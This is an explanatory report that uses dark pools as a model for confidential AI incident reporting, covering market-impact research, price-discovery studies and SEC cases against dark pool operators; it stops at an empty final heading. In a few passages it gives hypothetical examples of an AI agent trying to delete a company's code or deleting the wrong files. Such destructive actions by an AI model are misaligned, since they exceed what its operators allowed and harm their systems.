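# Dark pools as a model for confidential AI incident reporting: telling regulators, telling the public, and what other developers learn

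## What dark pools and confidential incident reports withhold, and from whom

A dark pool is a private trading venue that does not display orders to buy or sell shares before they execute. Its operator sees the orders, regulators can inspect its records, and the public learns of a trade only after it has happened. Several recent laws similarly require artificial intelligence developers to report certain safety incidents to a government office, and exempt those reports from public release. Defenders of both arrangements argue that openness would hurt whoever disclosed the information. Whether the reasons for a dark pool also justify confidential incident reports depends on what each hides, from whom and for how long.

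### Orders, trades and market impact

An order is an instruction to buy or sell. It reveals the direction, instrument, price, quantity and timing of the intended trade, according to *SoK*, a survey of methods for matching orders privately (Arote, Saiz and Kiffer, 2026). A trade happens when a buyer's highest price is at or above a seller's lowest. On a lit exchange, everyone can see an order while it waits for a match.

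Displaying an order hardly matters for someone buying fifty shares, but it can be expensive for a pension fund that wants 500,000 shares at $50, a purchase of $25 million. If sellers see the whole order, they can raise their prices, and quicker traders can buy first and sell to the fund afterwards. If the fund pays an average of 20 cents more per share as a result, the purchase costs an extra $100,000. Traders call this market impact, which means that a trader's own order, once others see it, moves the price against the trader. FINRA's *Can You Swim in a Dark Pool?*, an investor guide from the body that supervises American brokers, uses a sale of the same number of shares to explain why large investors avoid lit exchanges, where orders are displayed.

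The twenty-cent figure is invented but realistic. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested a standard formula on 178 days of trading in Apple shares. The formula is I/σ = c√(Q/V), where I is the price move, σ the stock's daily volatility, Q the size of the order and V the day's volume; the estimates of c were between 0.63 and 0.77. If c is 0.7 and a stock typically moves 2% a day on a volume of 5 million shares, an order for 500,000 shares is a tenth of the volume and moves the price by 0.7 × 2% × √0.1, or about 0.44%. On a $50 share, that is 22 cents by the time the order is complete, with a somewhat smaller effect on the average price.

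The formula describes orders that investors have already tried to disguise. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a survey of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, explains that institutions usually split a large order into a sequence of small ones. They use the same formula to estimate what the sequence will cost. So concealment reduces market impact but doesn't eliminate it, because other traders can still learn something from each completed trade.

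### What a dark pool hides

In a dark pool, the fund sends its order to the operator, who looks for a matching order and shows neither to the market. The pool therefore lacks pre-trade transparency (public visibility of orders before they execute). It does have post-trade transparency (public visibility of trades afterwards), because FINRA requires dark pools to report completed trades in listed shares, which then appear on the consolidated tape, a real-time public feed of trade data. FINRA also publishes weekly trading figures for each venue after a delay of two to four weeks.

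Arote and colleagues argue that a claim of privacy is incomplete until it states what is hidden, from whom, and at which stage. A conventional dark pool hides each order from everyone except the operator until it executes. The operator can read every order and so could misuse that information.

Dark pools also depend on the lit exchanges for their prices. They generally have to match or improve on the best public price, but their own orders don't contribute to the display that price comes from. CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, has warned that this weakens the incentive to display orders, which affects price discovery. Price discovery is the process by which trading brings scattered information about an asset's value into its public price. Economists disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect on price discovery.

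Dark pools handle a sizeable share of trading, though less than the term "dark trading" might suggest. The exchange operator Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026) puts off-exchange trading at 50.6% of American share volume in 2025. Only 18.7% of that took place on alternative trading systems, the legal category that includes dark pools, so they handled roughly 9.5% of all volume. The brokerage Rosenblatt's *Let There Be Light* puts dark pools' share at 17.74%, but it also counts platforms where a single dealer takes the other side of every trade. Rosenblatt also found that pools devoted to very large orders were among the year's worst performers. The standard justification for dark pools is a pension fund with 500,000 shares to buy, but such a fund is not their typical customer.

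### Incidents, near misses and the two aims of reporting

Definitions of an AI incident vary. From here on, this report uses the broad definition in Wei and Heim (2025), *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which counts any event that caused real-world harm or could have. An event that could have caused harm but didn't is a near miss. For example, if an AI agent tries to delete a company's code and a permission check blocks it at the last moment, that is a near miss, though the fault in the agent may be the same as in an incident where the code is deleted.

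Other definitions of an incident are narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the OECD and the EU's AI Act require actual harm, while the volunteer-run AI Incident Database also accepts near harms. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable models to report a still narrower class of events, called critical safety incidents.

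Leaving out near misses leaves out most of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another medical estimate is that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses.

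One of the two reasons people collect incident reports is to learn how to prevent the same thing from happening elsewhere. *WHO Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems* (Leape and Abookire, 2005) describes an intensive care unit where someone connected an oxygen tube to an intravenous line, sending air into the patient's bloodstream. The connectors looked alike and the lights were dim. A hospital that keeps this to itself can label its own tubes, but that is a weak remedy, and other hospitals learn nothing from the event. If the hospital reports it and an outside body finds the same mistake elsewhere, manufacturers can be asked for connectors that do not fit together.

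The other reason is accountability, which means holding someone responsible through penalties or orders to fix the fault. This can also improve safety, even if firms learn nothing from each other. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), which found that consumers filed about a tenth fewer identity theft complaints under laws that make companies report data breaches to their state's attorney general. This may be because the duty to report deterred careless practice.

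Wei and Heim write that learning and accountability "often point toward opposing design choices". A system built for learning needs candid reports, including reports of embarrassing mistakes that nobody else noticed. People are likely to stop being candid if those reports go to an agency that can impose fines. But a system that promises never to punish does little to hold anyone responsible. Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems, one for each aim.

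### Who might see a report

"Confidential" and "public" are too coarse for what follows. At least five audiences have an interest in an AI incident report, and they want different things from it:

- the regulator, which may investigate, penalise or warn others;
- other developers, who may have the same fault in their own systems;
- affected third parties, meaning people or organisations that the incident harmed or exposed to harm;
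- independent experts, who can check the developer's account of the cause;
- the public, which has to decide how far to trust the technology and those who oversee it.

A regulator-only report goes to a government body, and the public cannot obtain it. Whether it reaches other developers depends on what the government body does with it. All five audiences can read a de-identified report, but it omits the details that reveal who filed it or which organisation it concerns. In a members-only exchange, only participating organisations see each other's reports, so other developers may be well informed while an injured customer, or even the regulator, sees none of them.

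### The argument in four premises

The case for treating incident reports like orders in a dark pool runs as follows.

1. Publication exposes the reporter to costly reactions.
2. Fear of those reactions reduces reporting.
3. Restricting who can see the report removes the cost and leaves oversight in place.
4. The public still gets what it needs by another route.

Parts of this comparison are common in AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), for example, notes that some reporting systems allow confidential or anonymous reports to encourage filing. The published work closest to the whole comparison is *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025), which proposes a "semi-public" database of AI incidents in finance. It models the database on post-trade reporting and does not base its argument on dark pools.

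The easiest part of the argument to support is that publicity is costly. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, cite an estimate that companies lose 2.1% of their market value, on average, within two days of announcing a security breach. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $210 million. But this is a different kind of loss from the pension fund's $100,000. The fund did nothing wrong, and other traders gained at its expense. When a company's shares fall after a breach, investors and customers may have learned that its security was worse than they thought. Some of the loss is therefore a way of holding the company accountable, and a rule that prevents the loss also removes that accountability.

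There is also evidence that fear of legal consequences suppresses reports. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the law shielded the reports from use in court. But these were individuals stating their intentions, and a company has lawyers, shareholders and competitors to think about. Wei and Heim also note that firms worried about litigation sometimes keep fewer records. Promising confidentiality would not produce reports of incidents that a firm deliberately left unrecorded.

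The claim that oversight survives is weaker for AI incidents than for dark pool trades. Dark pool trades are routinely reported, and both parties and the operator know that the trade took place, whereas an AI incident may leave no trace outside the developer. Laube and Böhme formally modelled this problem for security breaches. In their model, firms must report breaches to an authority, which audits them and penalises any breach they left out. An audit cannot distinguish a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. Heavy penalties therefore punish firms that missed a breach as well as those that hid one, while light penalties leave concealment worthwhile. Even with optimistic assumptions about the benefits of reporting, Laube and Böhme predict that regulators may struggle to find a penalty at which the law does more good than harm.

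Justin Philip Flores commented on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an essay about a proposed exchange for AI incident reports. Flores wrote that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft go astray whether or not the pilot reports it, but a body that relies on AI companies to volunteer evidence can't independently see when something goes wrong.

Rules require dark pool trades to be reported on the consolidated tape, where the public can see them. Incident reports made only to regulators have no equivalent public record unless someone creates one. Gupta and colleagues describe this gap in finance, where regulators send confidential advisories to senior risk officers and the contents rarely reach the public. In their proposed database, regulators would publish the type of incident and its causes, give quantities as percentages and leave out the timing. Their test on 2,999 synthetic incidents suggests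 that such records could support useful analysis, but it does not show whether regulators would fill them in.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official who wrote the CircleID essay, proposes a simpler default of "reports confidential, lessons public". Accascina would allow exceptions for safety if they are narrow and time-limited and the company concerned is not the only judge of them. Otherwise a company can cite safety to withhold lessons that are only commercially embarrassing.

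A dark pool hides an order from other traders because they would profit from it at the investor's expense. Other AI developers are rivals in the same way, but they are also best placed to prevent the next incident. Hiding a report from them protects the developer that filed it but also keeps them from learning from the incident.

### The break-even condition

Confidentiality may bring in more reports, and it may also stop their lessons from travelling. A small calculation shows how the two effects trade off. Let r be the share of incidents that developers report, and d the share of reported lessons that other developers receive and use. The product r × d is then the share of all incidents that lead to learning across developers, meaning changes that developers make because of incidents that happened to others. With c for confidentiality and p for publication, confidentiality is better for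 learning only if

r_c × d_c > r_p × d_p.

Confidentiality has much less to offer where the law already compels most reports. Suppose that under publication developers report 40 of every 100 incidents, and others use the lessons from 90% of those, or 36. If confidentiality doubles reporting to 80, it must get more than 36 of those 80 lessons to other developers to do better than publication, so d_c must exceed 0.45. If a legal duty already holds reporting under publication at 70 in 100, the confidential system must get more than 63 lessons to other developers, and d_c must exceed about 0.79.

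These numbers are illustrative, because no one has measured r or d for AI. The 0.9 is a generous guess at how much developers learn from published incidents. If they use only half of what they read, the threshold in the voluntary case drops from 0.45 to 0.25. Whatever the numbers, if the regulator passes nothing on, d_c is zero and no increase in reporting can make up for it. Leape and Abookire reached much the same view from experience in medicine, where they judged the system for responding to reports more important than the system for collecting them.

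The condition also wrongly treats every lesson as equally valuable. If a legal duty brings in most of the severe incidents but hardly any near misses are reported without a promise of confidentiality, the calculation could favour publishing the severe incidents and keeping the near misses confidential. Wider circulation may not always be a gain, either. Laube and Böhme point out that firms which receive good advice drawn from other firms' breaches may free-ride on it and invest less in their own security.

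Learning across developers is only one of the aims. The calculation leaves out penalties, independent checks on the developer's explanation, and the people an incident harmed. A regulator-only system could easily pass the test even if an injured user never found out that the developer had reported the fault months earlier.

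## Equity dark pools and their effect on public prices

The simplest dark pools match buyers and sellers at the midpoint, the price halfway between the highest public bid to buy a share and the lowest public offer to sell it. If the public exchanges show a bid of $49.98 and an offer of $50.02, everyone in the pool trades at $50.00. Both sides save two cents a share compared with trading immediately on an exchange, but neither can be sure of finding anyone to trade with.

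### One order through a midpoint pool

Suppose the pension fund from the earlier example still wants to buy 500,000 shares. Its broker's software splits the purchase into many smaller orders and sends one, for 20,000 shares, to a midpoint pool. Nobody there is selling, so the order waits. Twenty minutes later, another subscriber sends an order to sell 12,000 shares. The operator matches the two orders at $50.00, and the remaining 8,000 shares of the fund's order stay unfilled in the pool.

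| When | Pool operator | Other subscribers | Regulators | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the order waits | The full 20,000-share order | Nothing | Nothing, unless they ask the operator | Nothing |
| At the trade | Both orders and the match | The seller learns that someone was buying | As above | Nothing |
| Seconds later | As above | The published trade | The trade report | Price, size and time of the trade |
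| Next morning | As above | As above | The history of both orders | As above |
| Two to four weeks later | As above | The pool's weekly total for that share | As above | The pool's weekly total for that share |

Dark pools must report trades quickly. In 2010 American rules gave them 90 seconds, and more than 99% of reports came within 30, according to *Do Dark Pools Harm Price Discovery?* (Zhu, 2014). FINRA cut the limit to ten seconds in 2013. Regulators get a fuller history from the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered in 2012. Brokers, including those that run dark pools, must send it a record of every order, change, cancellation and trade by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Regulators can therefore see the 8,000 shares that didn't trade as well as the 12,000 that did.

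The public learns much less. *Dark trading and price discovery* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2015) lists what stays hidden even after a dark trade appears on the tape: when the order arrived, its original size, whether the trader changed its price, and which venue matched it. The public never learns about orders that go unmatched. It is also often unclear whether the buyer or the seller initiated a trade. On a lit exchange, a trade at $50.02 usually means that an eager buyer accepted the seller's price, but a dark trade at exactly $50.00 doesn't show which side was more eager.

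The other party to the trade is the only outsider who knows its direction. The seller of those 12,000 shares knows that somebody was buying and may guess that more buying will follow. Some traders look for this information by "pinging", which means sending small orders into a pool to see whether they match a hidden order.

The dark pool keeps the trade secret for seconds, and the order behind it secret for as long as the fund is still buying. The order's details remain unpublished after the fund finishes buying, but by then other traders have little chance to use them to profit at the fund's expense.

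An incident report is more like a completed trade than a waiting order, because the event has already happened, so the dark pool precedent favours publishing at least the basic facts soon afterwards. The exception is an incident whose cause the developer hasn't yet fixed. If a report describes how to get past a safeguard that is still in use, attackers could exploit that information, much as fast traders exploit a half-finished purchase. That is a good reason to delay release until the fix is in place, but not to withhold the report permanently.

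### Why hiding orders can improve public prices

In a 2009 survey by CFA Institute, 71% of respondents called dark pools somewhat or very problematic for price discovery. Zhu, an economist at MIT, argued that dark pools can improve price discovery because they tend to draw the least informative orders away from public exchanges.

In the model, informed traders have paid to find out whether a share is about to rise or fall. Uninformed traders buy or sell for other reasons, such as investing a pension fund's contributions. Each can trade on the exchange, try the dark pool or wait. On the exchange, a market maker (a dealer who stands ready to buy and sell) always completes the trade but charges for it by buying below the midpoint and selling above it. The pool charges nothing extra, but if there are more buyers than sellers, it picks at random which buyers get to trade.

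An example shows why informed and uninformed traders fare differently. Suppose 20 informed traders know that a share will rise, so they all send buy orders to the pool. Another 80 uninformed traders also send orders, 40 to buy and 40 to sell. The pool then has 60 buy orders and 40 sell orders of equal size.

- Each buyer has a 40 in 60 chance of trading, so the informed traders fill 67% of their orders.
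- The uninformed buyers also fill 67%, but the uninformed sellers fill 100%. On average the uninformed traders fill 83%.

Informed traders know the same thing, so they trade on the same side and compete for the same counterparties, while uninformed traders are spread across both sides.

Whether this drives informed traders out of the pool depends on what the exchange charges. If the news will move the share price by $1 and trading on the exchange costs 25 cents a share, an informed trader makes 75 cents a share there. In the pool, the trader has a 67% chance of making $1, or 67 cents on average, so the exchange is more profitable on average.

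An uninformed trader, by contrast, does better in the pool than on the exchange. An uninformed buyer is certain to trade when the share is about to fall, because informed traders are then selling, but trades only 67% of the time when it is about to rise. Trading more often before a fall than before a rise costs the buyer about 17 cents a share on average. One order in six fails to trade, so if each failure costs another 20 cents a share in delay, that adds about 3 cents on average. The pool then costs 20 cents a share in all, against 25 on the exchange.

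In equilibrium, when a share's value is not very volatile, no informed trader uses the pool. When volatility is higher, the exchange becomes more expensive, and some informed traders move to the pool until the two venues are equally attractive to them. Under fairly general conditions, the pool still attracts a larger proportion of uninformed traders than of informed ones.

Zhu measures the effect on public prices with a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the number of informed orders on the exchange, and the noise is the typical size of the accidental imbalance between uninformed buyers and sellers there. If 20 informed orders arrive and the accidental imbalance is usually about 10, the ratio is 2. If half the uninformed traders then leave for the pool, the imbalance shrinks to 5 and the ratio rises to 4. If 5 of the informed orders move there too, the ratio is still 3. A higher ratio makes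 it easier for the market maker to infer from the orders whether the news is good or bad. In one of Zhu's numerical examples, adding a dark pool cuts the error in the public price from 7.1% of the share's volatility to 2.6%.

#### What publishing the dark trades adds

That result holds even if no one sees what happened in the pool. In Zhu's model, the public price becomes almost perfectly informative if the pool publishes its trading volume immediately after trading.

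The market maker can use the pool's published trade count to infer whether informed traders are buying on good news or selling on bad news. Suppose it knows that 20 informed traders are all on the exchange and that uninformed traders split evenly between the exchange and the pool. The exchange receives 60 buy orders and 40 sell orders. If the informed traders are buying, the uninformed orders on the exchange must be 40 buys and 40 sells, and the pool should have a similar mix, making 40 trades. If the informed traders are selling, the uninformed orders on the exchange must be 60 buys and 20 sells, and a pool with a similar mix can complete only 20 trades.

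Real markets are far messier than this, but a regulator could publish something similar about AI incidents, such as how many reports of each type it received in a quarter, without naming any developer. Such counts could help outsiders who already know a fair amount to interpret what they know, just as the pool's volume is useful to a market maker only if they can also see the exchange's orders.

#### Where the result stops holding

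When dark pools improve prices, they also make trading on the exchange more expensive. In Zhu's model, the market maker's charge, as a share of what the news is worth, equals the informed traders' share of all orders on the exchange. With 20 informed and 80 uninformed traders, the charge is 20 cents when the news is worth $1. If 40 of the uninformed traders leave, informed traders make up 20 of the remaining 60 and the charge rises to 33 cents. The higher charge also makes information less profitable, so fewer people pay to become informed.

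For this reason Zhu does not claim that dark pools leave people better off overall. In some cases in the model, they also make prices worse. When uninformed traders happen to trade heavily in the wrong direction, a market maker who expects the exchange's orders to be informative makes a bigger mistake than it would without a dark pool. The benefit to price discovery is smaller when private information stays private for longer. Zhu also constructed an example in which a dark pool harms price discovery even on average, because informed traders have a reason to switch venues and uninformed traders have little.

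### When traders are unsure of what they know

In Zhu's model, informed traders are never wrong. *Understanding the Impacts of Dark Pools on Price Discovery* (Ye, 2016) keeps the same kinds of trading venue but gives each informed trader a separate, imperfect signal. Some traders have strong evidence that a share will rise, and others have only weak evidence.

This changes which venue is better for a trader. In the earlier example, the share will rise or fall by $1, the exchange costs 25 cents, and the pool fills 67% of orders on the crowded side and 100% on the other. A trader who is 90% likely to be right makes an average of 55 cents on the exchange and 50 cents in the pool. One who is 65% likely to be right makes about 5 cents on the exchange and 8 cents in the pool. At 55%, the trader loses money on the exchange and also in the pool, which is more likely to complete the trade when the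 guess is wrong, so it is better not to trade. With these numbers, the pool is the best choice for anyone between 60% and 75% sure.

Ye shows that in every equilibrium of the model, traders with strong signals use the exchange, those with moderate signals use the dark pool, and those with weak signals stay out. The effect on public prices depends on how good the traders' information is. If most informed traders have strong signals, they stay on the exchange and the pool mainly removes noise from it, as in Zhu's model. If most have moderate signals, the pool draws away a larger share of informed traders than of uninformed ones, and the public price becomes less informative.

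Ye suggests that regulators watch dark trading most closely in companies that are young or small, have few analysts covering them, or spend heavily on research, because information about them is likely to be imprecise. AI incidents resemble these companies more than a large, well-studied firm. A developer may know that an agent deleted the wrong files but be only moderately sure why. If developers report tentative explanations confidentially and publish only those they are sure of, outsiders would miss much of the evidence while it is still useful. Nobody has tested this analogy for incident reports.

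### Evidence from Australia

American data make it hard to test which model is closer to the truth, because researchers can't identify individual dark pool trades and have to rely on the delayed weekly totals. Australian data are better. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš used records of trading in the 500 largest companies on the Australian Securities Exchange from February 2008 to October 2011, when it was the country's only stock exchange. The exchange required immediate reporting of every trade, so the records cover both lit and dark trades, timed to the millisecond.

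They separated two kinds of hidden trade. Block trades were worth at least A$1 million, or belonged to a portfolio worth at least A$5 million, and brokers negotiated them privately. They counted all other trades without public orders as dark trades, whether a computerised dark pool or a broker matched them. Late in the period, the average dark trade was worth only about A$10,000.

The first results support Zhu's account of who trades where. After A$10,000 of buying or selling on the lit exchange, the price moved permanently by an average of 3.62 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with 3.31 for dark trades and 0.15 for blocks. The medians for lit and dark trades were much further apart, at 1.91 and 0.03. Most dark trades carried hardly any information, but a few carried a lot. Trading on the exchange also became more expensive, as Zhu predicted. An increase in dark trading from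 zero to 10% of a share's dollar volume was associated with an 11% increase in the gap between bid and offer, from 128 to 142 basis points for the average share.

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš then asked whether dark trading made prices less efficient. In an efficient market, past price changes should be of little use for predicting the next one, so they measured how predictable each share's short-term price changes were each day.

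A simple correlation could mislead here, because traders might choose dark venues on days when prices are already behaving badly. To deal with this they used instrumental variables, which are factors that change the amount of dark trading but should have no other effect on the quality of prices. One set came from changes in the market:

- In November 2009 the exchange dropped a rule that made brokers display an order for ten seconds before trading it in the dark.
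- In mid-2010 it cut its fees and opened its own dark pool.
- The number of dark pools run by brokers grew from 4 to 16.

The other set used average dark trading that day in other companies of similar size. With both sets, more dark trading made prices less efficient, which matches the simple correlation, but the effects were larger.

The instruments have weaknesses. The rule changes affected every company at once, during years that included a financial crisis, so anything else that changed at the same time could distort the result. The instruments also predicted dark trading only moderately well. The usual test statistic for their strength averaged between 4.9 and 5.7 for the two sets, which Comerton-Forde and Putniņš consider adequate, though many economists want at least 10. The finding is more convincing because two quite different sets of instruments gave similar results, and because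 it held for large and small companies and in both halves of the period.

At low levels, dark trading did not harm price efficiency and may have improved it. Once dark trading passed roughly 10% of a share's dollar volume on a given day, prices were less efficient than they would have been without any. Going from 10% to 20% worsened the efficiency measures by 10–15% of a standard deviation in the simpler model and by 19–26% in the model with instrumental variables. In 2011, about 12% of the companies were above the 10% threshold on most days.

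Block trades did no overall harm until they made up about 40% of a share's trading, and prices were most efficient when they made up about 15%. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš suggest that brokers who negotiate blocks find large investors who would never have displayed an order, so these trades add to the market instead of taking business away from the exchange. The Australian results therefore favor block trades like the pension fund's purchase over the ordinary small trades that now make up most dark trading, which harm prices when there are too many of them.

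These results only partly fit Zhu's model, in which dark pools improve prices. One explanation is that all of Zhu's informed traders know the same fact, so the market loses nothing if a few of them stop looking for information. When each trader would have found something different, the market loses whatever the discouraged traders would have discovered. Informed traders profit from trading with uninformed ones, whose trading costs pay for the research. When uninformed traders trade with each other in dark pools, they save money, and less research gets done.

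This matters for incident reports because developers' knowledge is of the second kind. Each developer sees the failures of its own systems, and one developer's report can seldom replace another's. Outsiders such as academics and security researchers also do much of the work of finding faults, and they need public cases to study. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš recommended limiting the growth of dark trading rather than abolishing it, reasoning that the harm came from the amount of dark trading and did not seem to depend on how it took place. The 10% figure has no counterpart in incident reporting, but the pattern could well carry over. A confidential channel may be harmless if it takes a small part of the evidence and a rich public record exists, but damaging if it takes most of the evidence.

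### Choosing who gets into the pool

A dark pool protects its customers partly by keeping their orders secret from the public, but customers also care who else trades in the pool. *Differential access to dark markets and execution outcomes* (Brugler and Comerton-Forde, 2025) compared two kinds of midpoint pool in Australia between January 2017 and September 2019. Pools run by exchanges had to admit everyone, while those run by brokers could exclude high-frequency traders, which are firms that trade on their own account at very high speed, often by anticipating other people's orders.

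They measured how far the public price moved after each dark trade, as a sign of how much information had leaked. One minute after a trade in a broker's pool, the price had moved about one basis point less than after a similar trade in an exchange's pool. The difference was about a sixth of the average movement, and it was no longer detectable after half an hour.

To test whether brokers who run restricted pools simply have less threatening customers, Brugler and Comerton-Forde looked at three brokers that closed their pools during the period over regulatory and compliance concerns. Those brokers then had to send their customers' dark orders to the open pools. Matching these trades with similar ones at brokers that kept their own pools gave the same result. Pools that banned high-frequency traders outright also leaked less than pools that only let customers opt out of trading with them.

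A pool that excludes some traders offers its members fewer chances to trade. The study covers only orders that traded, so it doesn't show whether investors came out ahead once unfilled orders are counted. American dark pools may restrict access if they handle less than 5% of the market, as all of them do, while the European Union outlawed brokers' crossing networks, its version of these pools, in 2018.

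For incident reports, this suggests trying to exclude only the readers who would use a report to do harm before hiding it from everyone. But rival developers, who might use a report in a sales pitch, are also best placed to prevent a repeat, and excluding them would keep them from using it to fix the same fault.

### How much trading is dark now

Dark pools' share of American trading rose from 7.5% in 2008 to 16.6% in 2015, but was about 13% in September 2024, according to Rosenblatt figures cited for different years by Ye and by Brugler and Comerton-Forde. Cboe's figures, given earlier, imply about 9.5% for 2025. Traders Magazine's *STA Panels Assess Non-Traditional Liquidity* (2026) reported in October that off-exchange venues were still gaining market share.

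The Australian threshold of 10% applies to one company's shares on one day, whereas the 9.5% is a total for the whole American market, so comparing the two can't show whether American prices are safe. Heavily traded shares tend to have more dark trading, so the market total can be well above the level in a typical company. The total also doesn't show how high the level is in the companies where dark trading is most concentrated.

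Britain has had trouble measuring even the total volume of share trading. City AM's *FCA to publish London share trading data to defend UK public markets* reports that the usual estimates of trading in London counted only the London Stock Exchange's central order book, and left out dark pools and the exchange's own periodic auctions. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British markets regulator, responded in the summer of 2026 with a free data service. The FCA's introduction to the service, *Market activity reporter for shares*, shows that trading open to a range of investors is consistently around three times the amount suggested by the main exchange's data alone.

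The missing two-thirds included auctions, trades on rival exchanges and deals made directly with a dealer, as well as dark trades. Jakubowski (2026), in *FCA*, reported the regulator's estimate that only 27% of the value of British share trading went through central order books in October 2026, and the other 73% is a similar mixture.

The British case is useful because firms had been reporting these trades all along. The information was public but scattered, and people who looked in the obvious place saw a third of it. Incident reports could end up just as scattered if several governments each published their own summaries in their own categories. The FCA is also setting up a consolidated tape for shares, like the one the United States has had for decades.

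### Borrowed prices

A midpoint pool takes its prices from the lit exchanges, so it works only as long as other people display their orders there and bear the market impact. In *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026), the FCA describes central order books as still central to price formation, partly because they supply reference prices to other venues. It sees no need to force trading back onto them for now, but it will track their share of trading along with other signs of the market's health.

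Dark pools' dependence on public prices becomes clear when an exchange breaks down. Firms told the FCA that restricting where dark venues could get their reference price left the market more exposed to an outage at the main exchange. The regulator agreed to let dark venues take the price from a wider set of venues, though all of those still need someone to display orders publicly.

If most AI incident reports were confidential, developers and the public would need a comparable source outside the confidential system to learn which failures are common, how serious they are and which fixes work. Possible sources include the safety tests that developers publish with new models, academic research, lawsuits, journalism and the AI Incident Database. But tests mostly cover problems that somebody has already thought of, and lawsuits and journalism depend on harm that outsiders can see. None of these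 sources would pick up many near misses, although harmless incidents made up most of the reports in the hospital study mentioned earlier.

The public record may also get worse over time. In Zhu's model, the best-informed traders stay on the exchange because the pool might not complete their orders. A confidential incident report carries no such risk, since the government office accepts every report. The most informative incidents are often the most embarrassing, so developers have the most reason to keep them confidential. If given the choice, developers would probably publish minor incidents and report the informative ones privately, which is the reverse of the sorting that lets a dark pool improve public prices.

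A dark pool can leave price discovery to the exchanges because trading on the exchanges continues without it. A government office that received most of the important AI incident reports would have no equivalent public source to rely on. It would hold the best evidence, and unless it published lessons from that evidence, everyone else would have a poorer record than before.

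## Dark pool operators who misled customers, and the rules they must now publish

A dark pool's customers can't see who else is trading there or how the operator treats their orders, so they rely on what the operator tells them. Between 2011 and 2016, American authorities penalised several operators for misleading their customers. People outside an AI incident office would similarly rely on the office to tell them what it receives and who reads it.

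### Pipeline's hidden subsidiary

Pipeline opened its dark pool in 2004 for investors trading large blocks of shares. When a customer placed an order, the share's symbol lit up in orange on every other customer's screen, but they couldn't see the order's price or size, or whether it was to buy or sell. Pipeline advertised the pool as "predator-proof" and told its sales staff to say it had no trading desk of its own trying to exploit customers' orders.

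Customers of Pipeline, a dark pool operator, were mostly trading with a company that Pipeline owned. The SEC found in its 2011 settlement order, *In the Matter of Pipeline Trading Systems LLC*, that this subsidiary took part in 97.5% of the pool's trading in its first four months, and about 80% up to the end of 2009. The subsidiary also traded ahead of customers, which funds join dark pools to avoid. When its traders guessed that a fund was buying, they bought the same shares on other venues and then sold them to the fund through the pool.

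Pipeline made its customers' orders easier for the subsidiary to guess, though it did not routinely reveal them. It gave the subsidiary a data feed of the orange lights, which the subsidiary used to build a database of when each share was lit. Pipeline refused the same feed to at least one other trading firm because it feared the firm would use it to exploit customers.

Pipeline also came to judge its performance mainly by a measure that could miss this kind of harm. It compared the price of each trade with the average market price in the ten minutes before and after. Suppose a fund orders 100,000 shares when the price is $50.00. The subsidiary buys shares elsewhere, and the price rises to $50.10 and stays there. Fifteen minutes later, the subsidiary sells to the fund at $50.10. By Pipeline's measure the fund got a fair price, but it paid $10,000 more than the shares cost when it placed the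 order. The SEC found that prices generally moved further against customers who traded with the subsidiary than against those who traded with each other, though it accepted that other factors may have caused much of the movement.

Pipeline's filings with the SEC did not mention the subsidiary until March 2010, and the SEC brought its case in October 2011. Pipeline paid $1 million, and its chief executive and chairman paid $100,000 each, without admitting or denying the findings, according to The TRADE's *SEC fines Pipeline for "misleading" institutions over use of prop desk*. Most of Pipeline's contracts had mentioned that unnamed affiliates might trade in the pool, but few customers can have realised how much they traded. In a November 2011 company announcement, Mondo Visione's *Pipeline Ends Affiliate's Role In Block Market, Will Divest*, Pipeline said most of its clients were not comfortable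 trading while the subsidiary had access. Pipeline shut the subsidiary out and decided to sell it.

### eBX and Barclays

eBX told subscribers to its dark pool that it would not share their orders with anyone outside. But the technology contractor it had hired to run the pool also routed orders for its own customers, and from 2008 its routing business used information about subscribers' unexecuted orders. The routing business could tell when the pool was likely to offer a better price, and it filled far more of its orders there than other users did. The SEC (2012) fined eBX $800,000 after an investigation and a related examination of the firm.

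Barclays promised customers more active protection. In its pool, the second largest in the country in 2014, it sorted traders into six categories by how aggressively they traded, and customers could refuse to trade with the categories they distrusted. Barclays said it policed the pool continuously and ran weekly surveillance reports, but it did neither, according to the SEC's *Barclays, Credit Suisse Charged With Dark Pool Violations* (2016).

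Barclays also changed some of the ratings by hand. Most changes made a trader's rating worse, according to the SEC's summary, reprinted on the law blog BrokeAndBroker in *FULL TEXT Barclays and Credit Suisse SEC Dark Pools Settlement* (2016). But some moved aggressive traders, including Barclays' own market-making desk, into the safest categories, so customers who had blocked such traders traded with them anyway. Barclays also removed its largest aggressive trader from a marketing chart of the pool's top 100 participants. It used that chart for another 19 months, still stating in a footnote that the chart covered the top 100.

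New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, sued Barclays in June 2014. When he announced the settlement, he thanked Barclays insiders for helping the investigation (*New York Attorney General Eric T. Schneiderman Announces Landmark Resolutions With Barclays*, reposted by Mondo Visione, 2016). Barclays admitted breaking securities law, paid $70 million to the state and the SEC, and accepted an independent monitor. Credit Suisse, which had alerted two high-frequency trading firms to its customers' orders, settled the same day for $84.3 million. The SEC's investigation of Credit Suisse grew out of an examination of the firm.

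All three operators also left the key facts out of their SEC filings. Pipeline omitted its subsidiary, eBX omitted its arrangement with the contractor, and Barclays omitted its changes to the ratings. The SEC had a misleading description of Pipeline on file for more than five years. Only regulators could read these filings, so customers could not compare them with what the operators said elsewhere.

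### What dark pools must now publish

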